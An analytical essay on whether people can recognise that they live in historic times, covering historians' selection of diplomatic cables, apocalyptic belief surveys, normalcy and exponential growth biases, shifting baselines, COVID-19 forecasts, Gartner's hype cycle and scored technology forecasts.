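One of the cables the model ranked lowest was an unclassified administrative message about a review of the State Department's policy of not employing gay people. No other cable like it appears in the volumes for those years, so the model had little to learn from. The historians who included it knew how the movement for gay rights had developed since, which is the kind of knowledge Danto said the Chronicler cannot have. They also worked at a time when more people thought the subject belonged in a history of government.

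The model is an imperfect test of Danto's argument because it was trained on historians' selections for 1973 to 1978, which they made decades later and no observer in 1979 could have seen. Its failures also do not set a limit on what could have been predicted. It relied largely on word counts and labels, and an experienced diplomat who had read the same cables might have noticed things that these did not capture.

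### How good is the historians' verdict?

Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. An important negotiation could produce dozens of cables, and historians would print only a few of them. Risi and colleagues read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct selections. If all 83 count as correct, the share of flagged cables that were right rises from 13.5 to 55 percent. That is probably too generous, since a cable about an important negotiation may report only the date of the next meeting. A stricter check for flagged cables whose text matched one in the official record left the figure almost unchanged.

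The researchers did not report a similar count for the importance score, so its 2.2 percent may also be too low. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the whole collection concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. The people handling those cables evidently knew that these events mattered, but they could not have known which of the many cables about those events a historian would choose to print.

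Secrecy and urgency are also poor measures of what people thought historic. A diplomat may classify a cable as secret to protect an informant, or mark it urgent because the ambassador needs an answer that night. On the other hand, the historians did not read all two million cables, and if they looked first at those meant for senior officials, the importance score will seem more accurate than it was.

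Different historians might also have chosen differently. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that inclusion depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians. Risi and colleagues also ask how far scholars agree about which records are historic. If a second team of the same size picked only half the same cables, it would score only 50 percent when judged against the first. Without knowing how much historians agree, we cannot tell how much of the error was made by people in 1979.

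Few studies have formally tested historians' judgement. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking historians to predict what unseen documents will show, with a stated level of confidence, and checking the predictions when archives release the documents. One historian had concluded, without direct evidence, that a quarrel over Britain's First World War debts to the United States was effectively over by 1940. Records from both countries later showed that it caused friction for decades. The paper warns against assuming that historians are usually accurate in such cases, partly because experts in other fields forecast poorly. In the first year of the pandemic, social scientists predicted trends in depression, prejudice and political polarization no better than ordinary Americans did.

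Their proposal concerns what happened, not how much it mattered, and they have not yet reported results from a tournament. But it is relevant to judging importance. The historians' verdict is provisional, because a newly opened archive can change it. Written predictions would also guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one had guessed correctly. People who remember knowing at once that an event was historic may be remembering a judgement made later.

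Finally, the 2.2 percent success rate for diplomats' cables cannot be applied to people who say they live in special times. The rate reflects how few cables were selected for a printed record out of hundreds of thousands. By contrast, there are only a few dozen decades or centuries to compare with our own. How likely people are to be right that they live in special times depends partly on how common such times are.

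## Why might people want to live at a turning point?

People who think their time is special may partly want it to be. The best-known version of this idea comes from Frank Kermode's work of literary criticism *The Sense of an Ending* (1967). People are born and die in the middle of history, so they never see how it turns out. Kermode argued that they imagine an ending because it gives history a plot in which their own lives can have a place. Similarly, a reader who opens a novel at chapter ten cannot tell whether a quarrel there matters, but it looks important if she guesses that the book will end in a murder.

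Kermode noticed that most interpreters of the Book of Revelation expected the end soon, and he thought the end they imagined stood for their own deaths. He lists ten predicted dates between 195 and 1666. When the world did not end in 1000, some people counted from the death of Jesus instead of his birth, which moved the date to 1033. Joachim of Flora, who died in 1202, multiplied the 42 generations between Abraham and Christ by 30 years each and arrived at 1260. Some people cast the emperor Frederick II as the Beast of Revelation and others as the book's hero, depending on their party. He died in 1250, which fit neither story, but the speculation continued.

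Kermode found the same habit among modern scholars. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin studied crises as a recurring feature of history and still concluded that the twentieth century's crisis was the greatest. Kermode saw crisis as "a way of thinking about one's moment" rather than a property of the moment itself.

Kermode said it would be childish to argue that nuclear bombs produce more authentic feelings of crisis than the armies earlier generations saw in the sky. He may be right about the feelings, but only the bombs can destroy a city. He did not think everything people say about their own time is fiction, since he accepted that technology really was changing faster than ever before.

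A review in The Spectator (1967) asked whether Kermode went too far in inferring a general human need for beginnings, middles and ends from a desire for apocalypse. Perhaps some people can simply relax into the present. Kermode's examples cannot settle this, because they come mostly from poets, prophets and scholars who wrote about endings, and people who never thought about endings left nothing on the subject for him to quote.

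### How many people expect the end?

Pollsters ask people about the end of the world rather than about turning points. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, surveyed 1,409 Americans from five religious groups and one group with no religion. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll of many countries from May 2012, when the Mayan calendar running out that December was widely discussed.

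| Survey | What respondents believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | "We are living in the end times" | 39% |
| Pew, United States | Jesus will definitely or probably return in their lifetime | 10% |
| Billet and colleagues, United States | The world will end in their lifetime | Nearly one-third |
| Ipsos, worldwide | The end of the world is near | One in seven |

The wording of the question matters. At least 29 percent of Americans told Pew that these are the end times but did not say they expected Jesus in their lifetime. Some of them may believe that the end times last for centuries, and others may have meant only that things are going badly. Among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 76 percent said these are the end times, compared with 63 percent of evangelicals and 27 percent of Catholics. But 23 percent of people with no religion also said so.

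UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now* reports that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age in the survey by Billet and colleagues, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Some of this decline may come from asking about the respondent's lifetime, since younger people have more years left and so should give higher odds even if everyone agrees about the yearly risk. If everyone thought the world had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, a 25-year-old with 55 years left should put the chance of seeing it end at 42 percent, and a 65-year-old with 20 years left should put it at 18 percent.

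Billet and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs go with different reactions to danger. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), they randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending 10 percent of American GDP on it, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

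UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

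Pew's data on climate change are consistent with the finding about divine control. Beliefnet words the figures confusingly, but they appear to mean that 51 percent of people who believe in the end times call climate change a very or extremely serious problem, compared with 62 percent of people who don't hold that belief.

The researchers randomized the kind of risk but not the belief, so the survey cannot show that expecting the end of the world makes people see more danger. Seeing more danger could easily be what makes people expect the end. For example, someone who has read a lot about nuclear weapons and concluded that a war is likely has a reason to say that the world may end in her lifetime.

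### Endings and turning points

These polls only partly measure how many people think their era is decisive. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, and others the collapse of civilization or its transformation into a utopia. Still others think of a comet destroying the Earth.

An ending also doesn't have to be a turning point. A man who believes that God fixed the last day long ago may think he lives in dramatic times, but he does not think that anyone now alive can change the outcome. An American in 1787 could have believed that the new constitution would shape the next three centuries without expecting the world to end. The polls include people like the first man but not people like the second, so the true share of people who think their time is decisive could be higher or lower than a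 third.

Some answers may not be sincere either. In the Ipsos poll, 8 percent of people said the world would end in December 2012, but a University of Oxford post notes that few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The post argues that people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them. It suggests that some people may treat climate breakdown the same way, but says that climate scientists who predict catastrophe behave quite differently.

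### Does the wish come before the belief?

People who want to live at a turning point may be right that they do, but if the wish produces the belief, the belief is weaker evidence about the world. Correlations cannot show that the wish produces the belief, because people who believe they live in decisive times, for good reasons or bad, will probably find their lives more meaningful as a result.

A proper test would strengthen the motive in a randomly chosen group, without telling them anything about the state of the world, and check whether they then rated their era as more decisive than a control group did. It should also ask both groups about a gloomy claim unrelated to the era, because people in low spirits may agree with anything gloomy. If believing that one's era is decisive serves the motive, then leading people to believe this should weaken the motive.

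Psychologists have proposed several motives. The closest to Kermode's argument is the need for meaning, the sense that one's life is coherent and has a purpose. The conference poster *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, 2019) came nearest to the test just described. The researchers threatened the sense of meaning of some of their 141 students and strengthened it in the others. The students then responded to an article about the apocalypse by rating statements such as that a world-ending event in their lifetime was "a realistic possibility". Students whose sense of meaning was threatened believed in the apocalypse more than the others did, but only if they had initially reported little meaning in life.

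The result is tentative. The experiment had no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether the threat raised belief or the boost lowered it. The sample was also small for an effect that appears in only some of the participants. A second experiment, with 206 students, supported only part of the researchers' prediction. A threat to meaning made the least cynical people less keen on preparing for doomsday, as predicted, but it did not make cynical people keener.

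Kaslon then ran the reverse experiment in his thesis, *An existential function of doomsday*. He had 202 people read that the end of either the world or bookstores was near. The results did not support his prediction that news of the apocalypse would give more meaning to people who were cynical or whose lives lacked it.

The quest for significance is a different motive, though the two are easy to confuse. A monk who expects nobody to remember him may find his life full of meaning. Significance, as the psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses the word, is the sense of mattering and of having other people's respect. He and his colleagues developed the theory mainly to explain violent extremism, arguing that people who feel humiliated or unimportant are drawn to causes that promise to make them count. A turning point offers a great deal of significance, since helping to decide the future of humanity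 is a bigger role than helping to decide the future of an office. (People who build or sell a new technology may also have a plain financial interest in calling the moment historic.)

There is little direct evidence that this quest leads people to think their era is decisive. In Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse*, the psychologist Karen Douglas suspects that some believers in an imminent apocalypse resemble conspiracy theorists, who often feel powerless but think they know things that others do not. Even if she is right, this does not show that the feeling of powerlessness came before the belief. Researchers could test the idea better by excluding some participants from a group task and then asking them how important the present century is. The theory predicts that people who feel unimportant will favour turning points in which someone like them has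 a part to play. If they favoured all turning points equally, some other motive would be at work.

Terror management theory, which has inspired far more experiments, holds that awareness of death leads people to cling to worldviews that promise a way to outlast it, such as a religion or a nation. Researchers typically ask some participants to think about their own death and others to think about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain, then test whether the first group defends its worldview more strongly.

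When researchers applied this method to religious prophecies of the end times, thoughts of death increased belief among people high in religious fundamentalism and reduced it among people low in it. Thinking about death seems to have strengthened what each group already believed, so it cannot explain why anyone first adopts the belief. Research on religion in general has a similar gap. According to In-Mind's *Death and deities*, many experiments find that religious people believe more strongly when they think about death, but the results for non-religious people are much less clear.

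Even these effects are now in doubt, because the theory's central finding has repeatedly failed to replicate. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people in a repeat of a classic 1994 experiment and could not reproduce its result under any conditions. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis that handled the same data in many ways, most of which gave evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, also failed to replicate it, and their pooled effects did not differ significantly from zero. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and one with 784 Americans online.

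*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025) reports that 22 laboratories, with 3,447 participants, found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, as the theory predicts. It is doubtful whether the reminders also make people defend their worldviews. The failed replications mostly concerned patriotism and similar attitudes, and none repeated the experiment on the end times. But that experiment used the same method, so its result is weak evidence until others have repeated it successfully.

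The remaining account is that people want to belong to a group with a mission. For example, Joachim had divided history into three ages, and his followers wanted to know who would begin the third, as Adam had begun the first and Abraham the second. The Benedictines said it was Saint Benedict, while the Spiritual Franciscans said Saint Francis. Both orders evidently liked a version of history in which their own founder began the final age.

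Billet told DW that end-of-world thinking is a collective process and can help people cope with the fragility of their communities. People who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow it, can tolerate threats that distress others. This may explain why the belief is comforting once people have it, but it does not show that they adopted it for comfort. The high share of members who hold the belief in some churches doesn't show this either, because those churches teach about the end times and members could have learned the belief there without any special desire for a mission.

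In *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, Good (2026) varied whether people were thinking abstractly or concretely, and whether they were focused on making gains or avoiding losses. Neither had a statistically significant effect on belief in an imminent end.

None of these experiments shows that a motive causes people to believe their era is decisive. Kaslon and colleagues' first study comes closest, but it measured belief in a world-ending event.

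### Reasons to prefer ordinary times

People also have motives for believing that their era is ordinary. Most people's plans assume that the next thirty years will be roughly like the last thirty. A couple with a mortgage, two pensions and a child starting school would have to rethink many of their plans if they accepted that everything was about to change, and it is more comfortable not to. People who expect the change to be terrible may also avoid thinking about it out of dread.

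In five studies reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) had people respond to an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than those who did not. The researchers think this is because people without this belief hope to live on through their work, reputation or other people's memories, none of which would survive if humanity didn't. But many religions also teach that the world will end, which could make believers in a soul more willing to agree with the article.

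The later experiments dealt with this problem by changing what believers were thinking about. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes how researchers prompted some believers to think about living on through their impact on the world. These people then agreed with the article less than other believers did. The effect persisted when the article put the end 50 to 200 years away, too late to kill the participants or their children. People seem to dislike the thought of humanity ending even when they and their families would be safe.

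This is better evidence that a motive can change a belief than any experiment on wanting a turning point, because the prompt contained no information about whether the world would end. But the three experiments that used the prompt had only 80, 144 and 74 participants and come from the terror management tradition, so they need independent replication too.

Kermode notes that people can take a certain pride in "clerkly scepticism", the learned person's resistance to popular talk of the end. He gives the example of Adso, a monk who argued in 954 that nobody could predict the end of the world. Yet Adso had his own story about the end, which he said could not come until a Frankish emperor had reigned over the whole world in peace and laid his sceptre on the Mount of Olives.

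Finally, people may deny that the times are special because they do not want the duties that would follow. Anyone who accepts that the next ten years will decide humanity's future has a reason to give money, change jobs or at least pay attention. Belief in a coming end can excuse inaction just as well as denial can. Someone who believes God has settled the matter sees no need to pay for prevention, and Billet thinks that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to act on climate change. Both attitudes could also be sincere conclusions about what is possible. To tell excuses from sincere conclusions, researchers could give everyone the same evidence about a danger and tell a random half that those who judge it serious will have to spend a weekend working on it. If that half judged the danger less serious than the other half did, reluctance to do the work would have influenced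 their judgment.

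## When do people fail to see that their time is unusual?

People can mistake an unusual situation for an ordinary one even when they have nothing to gain by it. Most of the research concerns dangers that last minutes or months, such as a fire or an epidemic, so it may not apply to a whole era.

### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret signs of an abnormal situation as if things were normal. The idea comes from disaster research. In a 1986 inventory of the field's findings, the sociologist Thomas Drabek reported that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. In 1994, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon described normalcy bias as underestimating either the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause. Popular writers have since applied the term to events ranging from road accidents to the sinking of the *Titanic*, and some say that about 80 percent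 of people show the bias in a disaster. That figure is hard to interpret, because many people who react slowly know that something is wrong.

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 illustrates how hard it can be to recognize an unusual event while it is happening. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) reports telephone interviews with 803 survivors, 440 of them from the north tower, which the first plane hit. Survivors from that tower took about six minutes on average to leave their floor. Half had left within three to five minutes, depending on how high up they were, but a few took more than half an hour. Before leaving, 70 percent talked to others, 46 percent gathered their belongings and 3 percent carried on working. One person on a floor in the 60s, who felt safe in the building after seeing documentaries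 about it, went back to the fax machine to resend some documents.

The person at the fax machine fits normalcy bias well, but many of the others do not. When they first noticed that something had happened, 41 percent of survivors from the north tower already thought their own lives were at risk, and 52 percent thought so before they reached the stairs. People who saw more smoke and damage tended to take longer to leave, the opposite of what we would expect if disbelief were the main cause of delay. Some had to help injured colleagues or dig their way out. Others were "milling", the researchers' term for looking for information to make sense of an event before acting. In the statistical model that Averill and colleagues fitted to the interviews, signs of damage led people to seek information, which led them to make time-consuming preparations. Perceived risk had no direct effect on the delay.

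Other studies of the same evacuation give misperception a larger role. Several found that people who felt less at risk left later, according to *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*. The interviews also miss many of the people who stayed longest on the upper floors of the south tower, because they were still there when the second plane hit and did not survive. The average delay calculated for those floors is therefore too short.

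Waiting to check is often sensible. In the smoke alarm example, only about one alarm in twelve meant a fire, so going to look made more sense than running into the street. People also learn very little from an alarm alone. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station, where people took up to nine minutes to get out when they heard only an alarm. They took between one and seven minutes when announcements, staff or displays gave them more information. On September 11, the city's emergency operators generally told callers to stay put and wait for rescue, so some people who stayed were following official advice.

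To identify misperception, researchers have to ask what people believed as well as how long they waited. *Acute respiratory symptoms and evacuation-related behavior after exposure to chlorine gas leakage* reports on 44 people who noticed a chlorine leak themselves, mostly by sight or smell. Of these, 21 mistakenly thought the gas was harmless. But 25 of the 44 delayed leaving, so at least four delayed even though they thought the gas might be hazardous.

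There is therefore strong evidence that people often respond slowly to danger, but patchier evidence that they do so because they think everything is normal. "Normalcy bias" is a reasonable name for the mistake those 21 people made, but it is too broad as an explanation for every slow response. Judging one's own era is also very different from spending six minutes on a burning floor, because people have years to do it and can check many more than a few sources.

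### Exponential growth bias

Some dangers don't alarm people because they start small. A quantity that doubles every four months will be 8 times its original size after one year and 512 times after three. Someone who sees it grow by 7 times its original size in the first year, and expects the same increase each year, will predict only 22 times its original size after three.

| Time | Doubling every four months | Straight-line guess |
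|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 64 | 15 |
| 3 years | 512 | 22 |

The guess is exactly right after one year, which may encourage the person who made it, and about 23 times too low after three.

According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the economists Stango and Zinman define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The classic demonstration is an experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists increasingly cited it to support the claim that the disease had spread partly because people did not understand exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the experiment was badly flawed and that researchers accepted it too readily, although he thinks its conclusion was right.

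The case for the bias does not depend on that experiment. Teichman and Zamir (2022), who reviewed the subject for lawyers, call the evidence "wide and robust", and several experiments from the pandemic measured the size of the error directly. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, researchers described a spreading disease and asked people how many cases there would be. They gave some people a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

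| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of people biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26 percent a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The correct answers are what 974 cases would become after 30 days. At 26 percent a day, the disease adds about 253 cases on the first day. If it added the same number every day, the total would be:

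974 + 30 × 253 ≈ 8,600.

The median answer of 15,000 is well above this, so most people seem to have realized that the growth would speed up, and "linearize" is not quite the right word for what they did. But they greatly underestimated the speedup, and the median answer was still about 67 times too low.

People were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the disease. Cutting its growth from 26 to 9 percent a day would prevent 986,330 cases, but the median answer was 8,600. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 to 91 percent of participants expected others to underestimate the number of cases, but then tended to underestimate it themselves.

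The error can also affect what people are willing to do. In experiments with Americans in mid-March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast helped some participants work out the coronavirus's growth one step at a time. These participants then supported social distancing more than those who had received no help (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

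But in most of these experiments, the researchers told participants how fast the disease was growing and expected them to assume that rate would continue. In real life, whether growth will continue is usually the hardest part to judge. If 974 cases kept doubling every three days for 60 days instead of 30, there would be more than a billion, so the growth would have to slow eventually. A low forecast may come from poor arithmetic or from a reasonable belief that the growth is about to level off.

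### Shifting baselines

Slow changes are easy to miss because people judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they think is normal, and their idea of normal gradually changes too. This is known as a shifting baseline. A fisherman who started work in 1990 may think of that year's catches as normal, although his grandfather would have found them very small.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures as they become common. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and used a list of words to pick out those about the weather. For each county and each week of the year, they compared temperatures with the average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Some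 places had warmed much more than others since then, and some seasons more than others, so the researchers could test whether people still commented on temperatures that would have been unusual in the 1980s but had become common where they lived.

In cold weather, people posted more about the weather when a week was 3 °C colder than it used to be, but the extra posts disappeared in counties that had experienced such weeks for more than five years in a row. Moore and colleagues estimate that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and especially two to four. Hot weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but this result comes only from humid places and became weak and uncertain when the researchers included dry ones.

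One possible explanation is that people had adapted, perhaps by buying better coats, so the cold no longer bothered them. To test this, the researchers looked at the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had evidently stopped remarking on weather that continued to lower their mood.

A steady change can go unnoticed indefinitely if people compare the present only with recent years. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C a year, and its residents compare each summer with the average of the summers two to eight years earlier. The middle of that period is five years back, so each summer seems only 0.25 °C warmer than normal. After 80 years the town will be 4 °C warmer, but the latest summer will still seem only 0.25 °C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of this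 baseline to 40 simulations of the twenty-first century under very high emissions. In these simulations, Americans would experience large warming by the standards of 1981 to 2010, but in about a quarter of years the weather would seem cooler than normal.

The study measured what people posted rather than what they believed. Someone who has been through five mild winters may know that winters used to be colder but have nothing new to say about it. This may be why the result seems to conflict with Mastroianni and Dana's finding that people exaggerate how far public opinion has moved. Mastroianni and Dana asked their participants to think about the past. Nobody asked the Twitter users to compare this winter with those of the 1980s, and few people do so spontaneously. People may therefore overlook a change from day to day and still overestimate it when asked about it in a survey.

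A person could easily be subject to both shifting baselines, which affect what people consider normal now, and the end-of-history illusion, which affects how much they expect to change later. They would forget how different things used to be and expect them to stay as they are.

### Forecasting COVID-19 from inside the pandemic

The first months of COVID-19 are a useful test because many people made numerical predictions before the outcome was known. In one German survey from mid-March 2020, participants estimated how many people in the country would die of the disease by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median estimate 16 days later.

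In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) mention that survey and report a larger one they ran in Britain in April 2020. They asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public to make four forecasts for the end of the year.

| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
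| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |
| World deaths per 1,000 infections | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |

Normalcy bias describes these errors poorly. Britain was in lockdown by April, so people could hardly have thought that things were normal, and they also thought the disease was much deadlier than it was. Their biggest mistake was underestimating how far it would spread. This fits exponential growth bias, because infections compound, but a simpler explanation is that some people may have counted only infections confirmed by a test. They would then have given too low a figure for infections and too high a figure for deaths per infection, even if they understood the epidemic quite well. The infection figure used to check their answers is also an estimate, which the researchers calculated from the number of deaths.

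For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the right answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about three of the four outcomes would have fallen within a typical person's ranges. On average, 1.8 outcomes fell within an expert's ranges and 0.5 within a member of the public's. For deaths, only 36 percent of experts and 10 percent of the public gave a range that included the actual figure. "Expert" was a broad category. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, and only 19 of the 140 experts were epidemiologists.

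Specialists did not always do better. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes a series of surveys of American disease modellers. On March 16 and 17, 2020, 18 of them forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by March 29. Recchia and colleagues point out that the actual number, 139,061, was above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered likely. The group did better with a much longer forecast. The official count of American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 379,705, within the group's combined range of 195,000 to 1.2 million.

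People sometimes overestimate epidemics. Forecasts made during the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high. Researchers had presented seven of them as best cases, and four of these still predicted more deaths than occurred. The Ebola and COVID-19 forecasts were both overconfident. Anyone who had learned from Ebola to discount every alarming forecast would have done badly in 2020, when most forecasts were already too low.

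### When to expect each error

People seem most likely to overlook an unusual situation when it begins gradually, grows by compounding, and is unlike anything they have experienced. COVID-19 met all three conditions in early 2020. There were few cases at first, they were doubling every few days, and hardly anyone in Europe or America could remember a pandemic on that scale. Compounding growth may also be one reason some forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

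By contrast, people are more likely to overrate an event that is sudden, vivid and all over the news, as the availability heuristic would predict, because such events are easy to recall. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that Americans who had experienced more record-breaking hot days rated the daytime heat of 2022 as more excessive compared with earlier years. So people who ignore a gradual warming trend can notice it when it breaks a record. But ten additional record days raised the average rating by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and they made no clear difference to whether people believed in climate change.

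Lack of experience can contribute to both underrating and overrating the events of one's own time. People who have never seen a disaster have no example to recall, so they may not take a threat seriously before it does visible harm. Afterwards they may overrate the disaster because they have no earlier one to compare it with, as young Americans may have done after September 11.

Experience can also mislead people. One survivor of the September 11 attacks, who was on a floor in the 70s of the north tower, had been there when a bomb went off beneath the World Trade Center in 1993. In 2001 this person looked around the floor, took some pictures and waited for instructions over the loudspeakers. Having lived through a lesser disaster may have made the new one seem familiar.

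These conditions are inferred from separate studies of different subjects, and no single experiment supports all of them. They do suggest that people can overrate one part of their own time while underrating another, so asking whether they overrate it as a whole may be too simple. The Americans who seldom thought of the computer in the 1986 survey, for example, had watched it improve for decades without a particular day to remember.

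## How often are insiders wrong about their own technology?

Few of the Americans who overlooked the computer in 1986 had helped build one. Insiders, the people who build, fund or research a technology, are much less likely to overlook it. But they also have more to gain from persuading others that it will change the world, and they make many of the boldest claims about the present.

### The hype cycle

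The best-known account of how such claims turn out is the hype cycle, a proposed pattern in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and partly recover. The research firm Gartner divides it into five phases. The first is the innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough that attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. At the peak of inflated expectations, early publicity produces some success stories and often many more failures. In the trough of disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, suppliers release second- and third-generation products and more companies pay for pilot projects. Finally, mainstream adoption takes off on the plateau of productivity.

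According to Gartner (2025), an innovation often takes three to five years to complete the hype cycle, "but some fall off along the way". Companies use hype cycle charts to decide when to invest, and Gartner (2026) presented its latest one for AI on October 1.

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) traces the hype cycle curve to two theories. One describes a wave of excitement that rises and falls, and the other an S-curve of improving performance. Combining them makes it unclear what the height of the curve measures. Gartner changed the label on the vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations" in 2009, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. For example, a fatal accident makes a technology more visible but lowers people's hopes for it.

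Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar panels and generating electricity from gasified coal, they also compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Without one, two analysts can put the same technology at different points on the curve and nobody can show which is wrong. Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, were still looking for evidence of the model's "proclaimed capacity" to forecast.

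The investor Michael Mullany checked what became of the technologies on Gartner's old charts. In an article that Predictive Analytics World excerpted, he notes that object-oriented programming, which was on the first chart in 1995, is now so common that nobody remarks on it. Emergent computing, also on that chart, has disappeared from public view, and speech recognition took decades longer than expected. Of the more than 200 technologies he found on the charts for emerging technology, about 50 appeared in only one year.

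The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not come back. If both estimates describe the same technologies, and all those that recover reach widespread adoption, the share that enters the trough is:

0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

About half of the technologies enter the trough, and three in ten stay there. The rest follow other paths; cloud computing, for example, became widespread without a bust.

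These figures are rough. A technology can drop off a chart because it failed, because it became ordinary, or because Gartner merged it with another entry, as it did with "operational AI systems" in the chart from Gartner (2024). A technology counted as "not yet recovered" may also still recover. A check in 2000, for example, would probably have counted speech recognition as a disappointment.

A technology's position on the curve is a poor guide to where it will go next. Gartner (2010) placed both media tablets, such as Apple's new iPad, and 3D televisions at the peak. Tablets sold in the tens of millions within two years, while the big manufacturers had given up on 3D televisions by 2017. CIO Wiki credits Gartner's 1999 chart for online business with predicting the dot-com bust, but one correct prediction is weak evidence unless we know how the others turned out. Also, any technology that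 disappoints people can be said to fit the curve so far.

According to The Economist's figures, a technology in the trough of the hype cycle is more likely to stay there than to recover. Enthusiasts sometimes still take disappointment as an encouraging sign, because in the hype cycle recovery follows the trough.

### Forecasts that researchers have scored

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called 100 innovations "very likely" to appear by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined those innovations, which eight reviewers judged. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the exercise, considered the method reasonable.

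Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. They also describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. The success rates differ widely:

| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
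|---|---|---|
| Wise | Fulfilled, or on the way to being fulfilled | Under half |
| Albright | Reviewers judged the forecast good and timely | Under half |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |

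Different scoring rules explain some of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010, the allowed error was six years, so the technology had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 1998, the forecast failed. It would have succeeded under Kott and Perconti's rule because the technology existed by the predicted date.

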